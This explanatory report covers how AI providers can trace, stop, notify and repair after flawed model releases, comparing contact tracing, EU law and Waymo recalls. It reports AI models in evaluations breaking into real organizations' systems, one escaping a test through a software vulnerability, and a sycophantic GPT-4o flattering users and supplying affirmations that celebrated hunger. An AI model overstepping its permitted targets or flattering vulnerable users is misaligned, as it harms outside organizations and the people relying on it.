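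The groups are comparable only if the provider chooses them well. Employees and enthusiastic volunteers use a product differently from everyone else, and they may be quicker to report a fault. Random assignment largely solves this problem, even for differences nobody has thought of. If the provider in the earlier example had randomly assigned 10,000 of its 100,000 users to B, about 1,600 would have been developers instead of 7,000. B would then have drawn about 60 complaints if it were no worse than A, so 150 complaints would be strong evidence of a flaw.

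Random assignment can also separate the effects of changes that begin on the same day. If the provider uses a separate coin toss for each change to decide whether an account gets it, the second change will be about equally common among accounts with and without the first. Comparing those two groups then shows the first change's effect. For instance, Anthropic could have given the instruction to write less to a random half of Opus 4.7 users, even though users choose the model for themselves.

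A small first group of users can easily miss a rare flaw. If a flaw causes one additional complaint for every 2,000 users, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 61% chance of producing none. Some faults also get worse only after the trial ends, as the routing error of August 2025 could have. Each account also has to stay on one version, because if every request goes to a randomly chosen version, a general complaint about the week's answers cannot be matched to either one.

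### One test environment and four AI companies

A series of incidents in 2026 led back to a source outside the AI companies. The flaw was in a testing environment rather than a model version, but the tracing problem was much the same. Irregular, a security company, tests AI models' hacking skills before release by having them try to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

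Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23 in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, all during tests involving Irregular's environment. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have uncovered these cases.

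Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website and that related incidents had occurred at other companies, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta confirmed an incident of its own in early August, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents share one faulty test environment, they raise questions about how the companies manage a supplier, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would mainly raise questions about the models.

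A careful case definition matters because other incidents that summer looked similar but had different causes. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for its tests, and some then acted outside the permitted targets. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Counting every attack by an AI model on a real system would have combined incidents from at least three sources.

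The shared environment doesn't explain all of the models' behavior either. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it recognized that its targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, so in epidemiological terms, the models had the same exposure but differed in susceptibility.

Once the source was known, the next step was to find out which of Irregular's other clients had been exposed. Martin (2026) asked the company this question for *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an article for the security news site The Record. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing but did not answer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers only to "a few of our customers". After Google's disclosure, Irregular said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July. If so, the clients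 with known incidents learned of the problem promptly, but the public waited up to seven weeks for the fourth name.

A client with no known incident may still have been exposed. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the true rate was 1 in 10,000 and each run carried the same independent risk, a client with 5,000 runs would have had about a 61% chance of seeing no incident. Fixing the environment could protect even clients that Irregular had not yet checked. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests.

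Finding who was exposed in the past depends on identifying the exact source. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web domain. This fits the incident at OpenAI and one of those at Anthropic, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and in another it scanned about 9,000 internet targets after failing to reach the fictional one. All of these incidents involved an open internet connection. A list of clients who ran the scenario with the matching name would therefore be incomplete, and the search should cover everyone whose tests had unintended internet access.

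Anthropic's own search shows how easily an exposure list can be incomplete. In August, Anthropic discovered that its first review had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026; the earliest it had previously reported was from April. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Any other client that had checked its test runs only back to April would have needed to go back at least to January.

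## Stopping, notifying and correcting after a flawed release

A provider that finds a flaw in a released version has to stop further exposure, tell the people already exposed, and repair the damage the flaw caused. If the model is hosted, the provider can stop exposure without tracing anyone, because it can change what its servers run for everyone at once.

### Stopping a hosted version

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it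 began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The exposure window was about five days for some users. It included two flawed versions, one before the change to the prompt and a probably milder one after it. A small number of users had also tried the update in a test before its release. They seemed to like it, so a search that started from complaints would probably have missed them. None of this affected the withdrawal, because OpenAI could roll back the model without knowing who had used it.

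Sometimes a provider stops a model for everyone because it can't identify the smaller group that must lose access. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order followed a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and came three days after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

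The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and that the models returned with new safeguards. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some US organizations had regained Mythos 5 earlier under a separate government approval. The suspension disrupted users more than OpenAI's rollback had, because they lost the models altogether instead of going back to an earlier version.

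Stan calls the order an "unprecedented AI model recall", but it did not recall any answers that people had already received. A rollback does not recall them either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the sycophantic GPT-4o for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. Someone who was really ill could have reread such a reply weeks after the rollback. If they had continued the conversation, the restored model would also have received the flawed reply as input, because a chat model normally processes the earlier messages before it answers.

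Neither measure reaches downloaded weights, because each copy keeps the flaw until its owner replaces it.

### Central and local matching

During the COVID-19 pandemic, designers of contact-tracing apps had to decide where to match patients with their contacts. The apps exchanged random, frequently changing identifiers over Bluetooth when phones were near each other. In a centralized app, a patient's phone uploaded a record of its encounters, and a health authority's server identified the contacts to warn.

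Apple and Google released a decentralized system in May 2020. Each phone kept the identifiers it had received. People who tested positive could upload the keys their phones had used to generate identifiers. Every other phone downloaded those keys and checked for matches itself, so the server held no record of who had met whom.

A model provider has a similar choice. In central matching, it searches its own logs and contacts the exposed accounts:

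1. Engineers establish which servers ran the flawed version, when, and under what conditions it produced faulty answers.
2. They search the logs for those answers and group them by account.
3. The provider sends each account the times and request identifiers of its faulty answers, with advice on what to do.
4. Companies that passed the answers on use this list to find and contact their own users.

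In local matching, the provider publishes a description of the flawed version and customers do the searching:

1. The provider publishes a notice that software can read. It lists every name the version had, including aliases, along with the platforms, start and end times, and any further conditions.
2. Each customer's software downloads the notice and searches the customer's own logs.
3. The customer checks the matching jobs and contacts anyone who relied on them.
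4. If the provider later corrects the dates, the software repeats the search.

Security teams already search bills of materials this way when an advisory names a vulnerable version of a program.

A version and a date range are often too broad to identify the faulty answers. If a flaw affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, a customer would have to check about 125 answers for each faulty one. The provider could instead borrow from the phone system, attaching a random identifier to every answer and later publishing the identifiers of the faulty ones. Customers who had saved the identifiers could then find exactly those answers. A million 16-byte identifiers would fit in a 16-megabyte file, which would reveal how many answers were faulty but not who had received them. No AI provider appears to do this, and it would work through a reseller only if the reseller passed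 the identifiers along.

| | Central matching | Local matching |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Accounts in the provider's logs | Anyone who sees the notice and has suitable records, including people who run downloaded weights |
| Privacy | The provider uses data about its customers, and might need data about their users too | Customers' records stay with them, but the flaw becomes public |
| Speed | The provider must search its logs before it can write to anyone | The provider can publish at once, but customers may not check for weeks |
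| Logs needed | The provider's | The customers' |

Local matching should work better for models than it did for phones. A phone app can detect a contact only if both people use it, so an app used by 30% of people covers about 9% of contacts. A model provider can publish a notice about every flawed version, so if 30% of customers check the notices and keep good logs, they can find 30% of the exposure.

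Local matching adds less privacy here than in phone contact tracing. A central server for phone contact tracing gains a new record of who met whom, whereas a model provider already knows which account sent each request. Local matching mainly protects people who use other companies' products built on the model, because the provider has no reason to learn their names.

Using both methods can reach companies that one alone would miss. Suppose 10,000 companies are exposed. The provider has a working address for 90% of them, and half of those read the message, so central matching reaches 4,500. Suppose also that 40% check published notices and 60% of those have adequate logs, so local matching reaches 2,400. If the two groups overlap only by chance, the two methods together reach about 5,800.

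Most people who use a chatbot at home will never search a log, so they depend on central matching. The provider could put a warning in the affected conversation, where the user would see it on returning to the faulty answer. Central matching is also safer than a public notice if the flaw is a backdoor, because the notice could tell attackers how to exploit copies that their owners have not yet replaced. But if the flaw is in downloaded weights, a public notice may be the only way to reach most of the people running them.

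### Duties in European law

The EU AI Act contains a duty to stop and notify, but that duty does not apply yet. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its importers and deployers (the organizations that use the system). If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

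High-risk systems include many used in hiring or credit scoring. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not in this category, so Article 20 would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update. Where the article applies, it requires a provider to know its customers but not to trace everyone who received an answer. A bank that told its own customers about a flawed credit-scoring system would be doing more than the article requires.

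These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the start to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Commission may also limit the duties for some of those products where the other laws protect people at least as well, and it has until August 2, 2027, to specify which.

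The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers of hardware and software products to report some security problems. These reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and the rest of the Act's rules follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, a manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and details within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or about a month after the detailed notification for an incident. The deadlines can start running when a manufacturer receives a customer complaint or sees a news story, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

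The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. Local matching needs a machine-readable notice, which the version of the Act on Springlex (2024) calls for where appropriate.

The Act covers few flaws in a model's behavior, though. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, as Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* shows. A backdoor might qualify if attackers were using it, but flattery and misread invoices would not. The Act treats a remote service as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it, according to Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions*. It could therefore cover an app that relies on its maker's own hosted model, but may not cover a model that customers reach only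 through an API.

### Recalls by software version

Recall law for physical products already deals with software versions. In the United States, standalone medical software must include its version number in its device identifier, so a hospital can compare its installed copy with a recall notice. Device makers can "correct" a product without taking it back, but they must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days any correction that reduces a health risk. The FDA's definition of a correction includes monitoring patients, so a recall can extend to people already treated with a faulty device.

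Driverless cars are a closer parallel to a hosted model because one company often owns the vehicles and controls their software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports its recalls to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) defines the recalled product as driving software that predates the November 7, 2024 release, on 1,212 vehicles. A 2026 recall over flooded roads instead set the cutoff at a change to how the cars operated. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo's driving systems as they were before April 20, when the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

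A recall over freeway construction zones, filed in the summer of 2026, shows the whole process. The amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| April 20 | Waymo's safety committee began the meetings that led to temporary limits on freeway driving |
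| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | The committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers could find and address the causes |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall |
| June 16 | Waymo began installing corrected software |
| June 25 | Waymo began to resume freeway driving |
| June 29 | Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the corrected software |

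Waymo's recall covered 3,871 units of its fifth-generation driving system. The company identified them from its records of which vehicles could drive on freeways without a driver and which software each ran. It estimated that 100% had the defect, although the two groups of incidents in the filing involved only 13 entries into construction zones. The recall population is therefore closer to a list of exposed users than of affected ones.

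The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a zone. The last update came 41 days after the May restrictions, but the restrictions protected the public in the meantime.

Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. The filing does not mention contacting passengers who had been in a car during an incident. Not contacting them is reasonable when the danger ends with the ride, but a chatbot's advice can cause harm long after the conversation.

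Federal law also requires follow-up. After the 2025 recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file eight quarterly progress reports and reminded the company that it could not legally sell defective units until it had fixed them. In the flood case, NHTSA (2026) did not accept the interim limits as sufficient and asked Waymo to describe a permanent remedy. No comparable system requires AI providers to report how many exposed customers have repaired their work.

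Installing a fix everywhere doesn't prove that it works. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo stopped freeway trips and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles before it had a final remedy. The cause may differ from the one in June, although California's regulator cited repeated entries into construction zones when it banned the cars from freeways.

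Waymo's school-bus recall also raises doubt about whether a fix worked. In December 2025, the company reported that every affected vehicle had received an update to stop it from passing school buses with flashing lights, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

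### What AI providers have told users

AI providers have mostly notified users through public posts. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that its release notes had said too little. After the rollback, OpenAI told users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had removed an "overly flattering or agreeable" update. A longer post on May 2 added the dates, so users could work out which conversations to reread.

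In that post, OpenAI did not describe any attempt to contact individual users. It promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations. Such announcements would help users notice a flaw, but not identify afterward which of their answers came from the flawed version.

Anthropic's post about the Claude Code flaws in April 2026 was closer to a local notice. It listed the dates and affected models for all three flaws, and the client versions that contained the fixes. Developers could check their saved sessions against these details, but only by hand. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23. This returned some of the allowance that the caching bug had probably wasted, and Anthropic didn't have to identify who had lost it. Unaffected subscribers benefited too, while anyone who had already canceled presumably got nothing. The reset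 did not correct any code that Claude had written while the flaws were active.

Claude Code also shows that notifying users may not change what they do. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in March, it explained the change in a message inside the product. It later added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most users kept the lower default. Users might respond better to a notice about faulty answers, since they would have a specific problem to fix, but a provider should not assume that everyone it notified has acted.

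Direct contact does happen. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers after the Dragos experiment, although that incident concerned private data rather than faulty answers.

### Repairing what remains

The main reason to trace after a rollback is repair, which is easiest when a customer can repeat the work. Suppose a firm used a model with an image bug to read 20,000 invoices. It can run them again on the corrected version and compare the results. If 600 amounts differ, staff need to check only those against the original images. They might find that the flawed version was wrong in 400 cases and the corrected one in the other 200. The firm would then have to correct any payments, accounts or tax returns that used the 400 wrong amounts.

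A derived model may need retraining from a corrected parent, or on data without the faulty answers. Its developer should then test the new model for the original flaw, because a general test might miss it. Any customers who had access to the old model would also need a notice.

A provider could borrow a method from medical-device recalls to find out whether customers have made these repairs. US recall guidance describes effectiveness checks, in which the company contacts some or all of the recipients to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. A model provider that had notified 2,000 companies could survey a random sample of 200. If all 200 replied and 120 had finished their repairs, the share of all notified companies that had finished would probably be between 53% and 67%, and the provider would know to send reminders.

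Rerunning a prompt cannot repair every harm. If a sycophantic model encouraged someone to leave a job or stop a treatment, a better answer a week later would not reverse the decision. The provider can still tell the person that the advice came from a faulty version, which may help a great deal if they have not yet acted on it.
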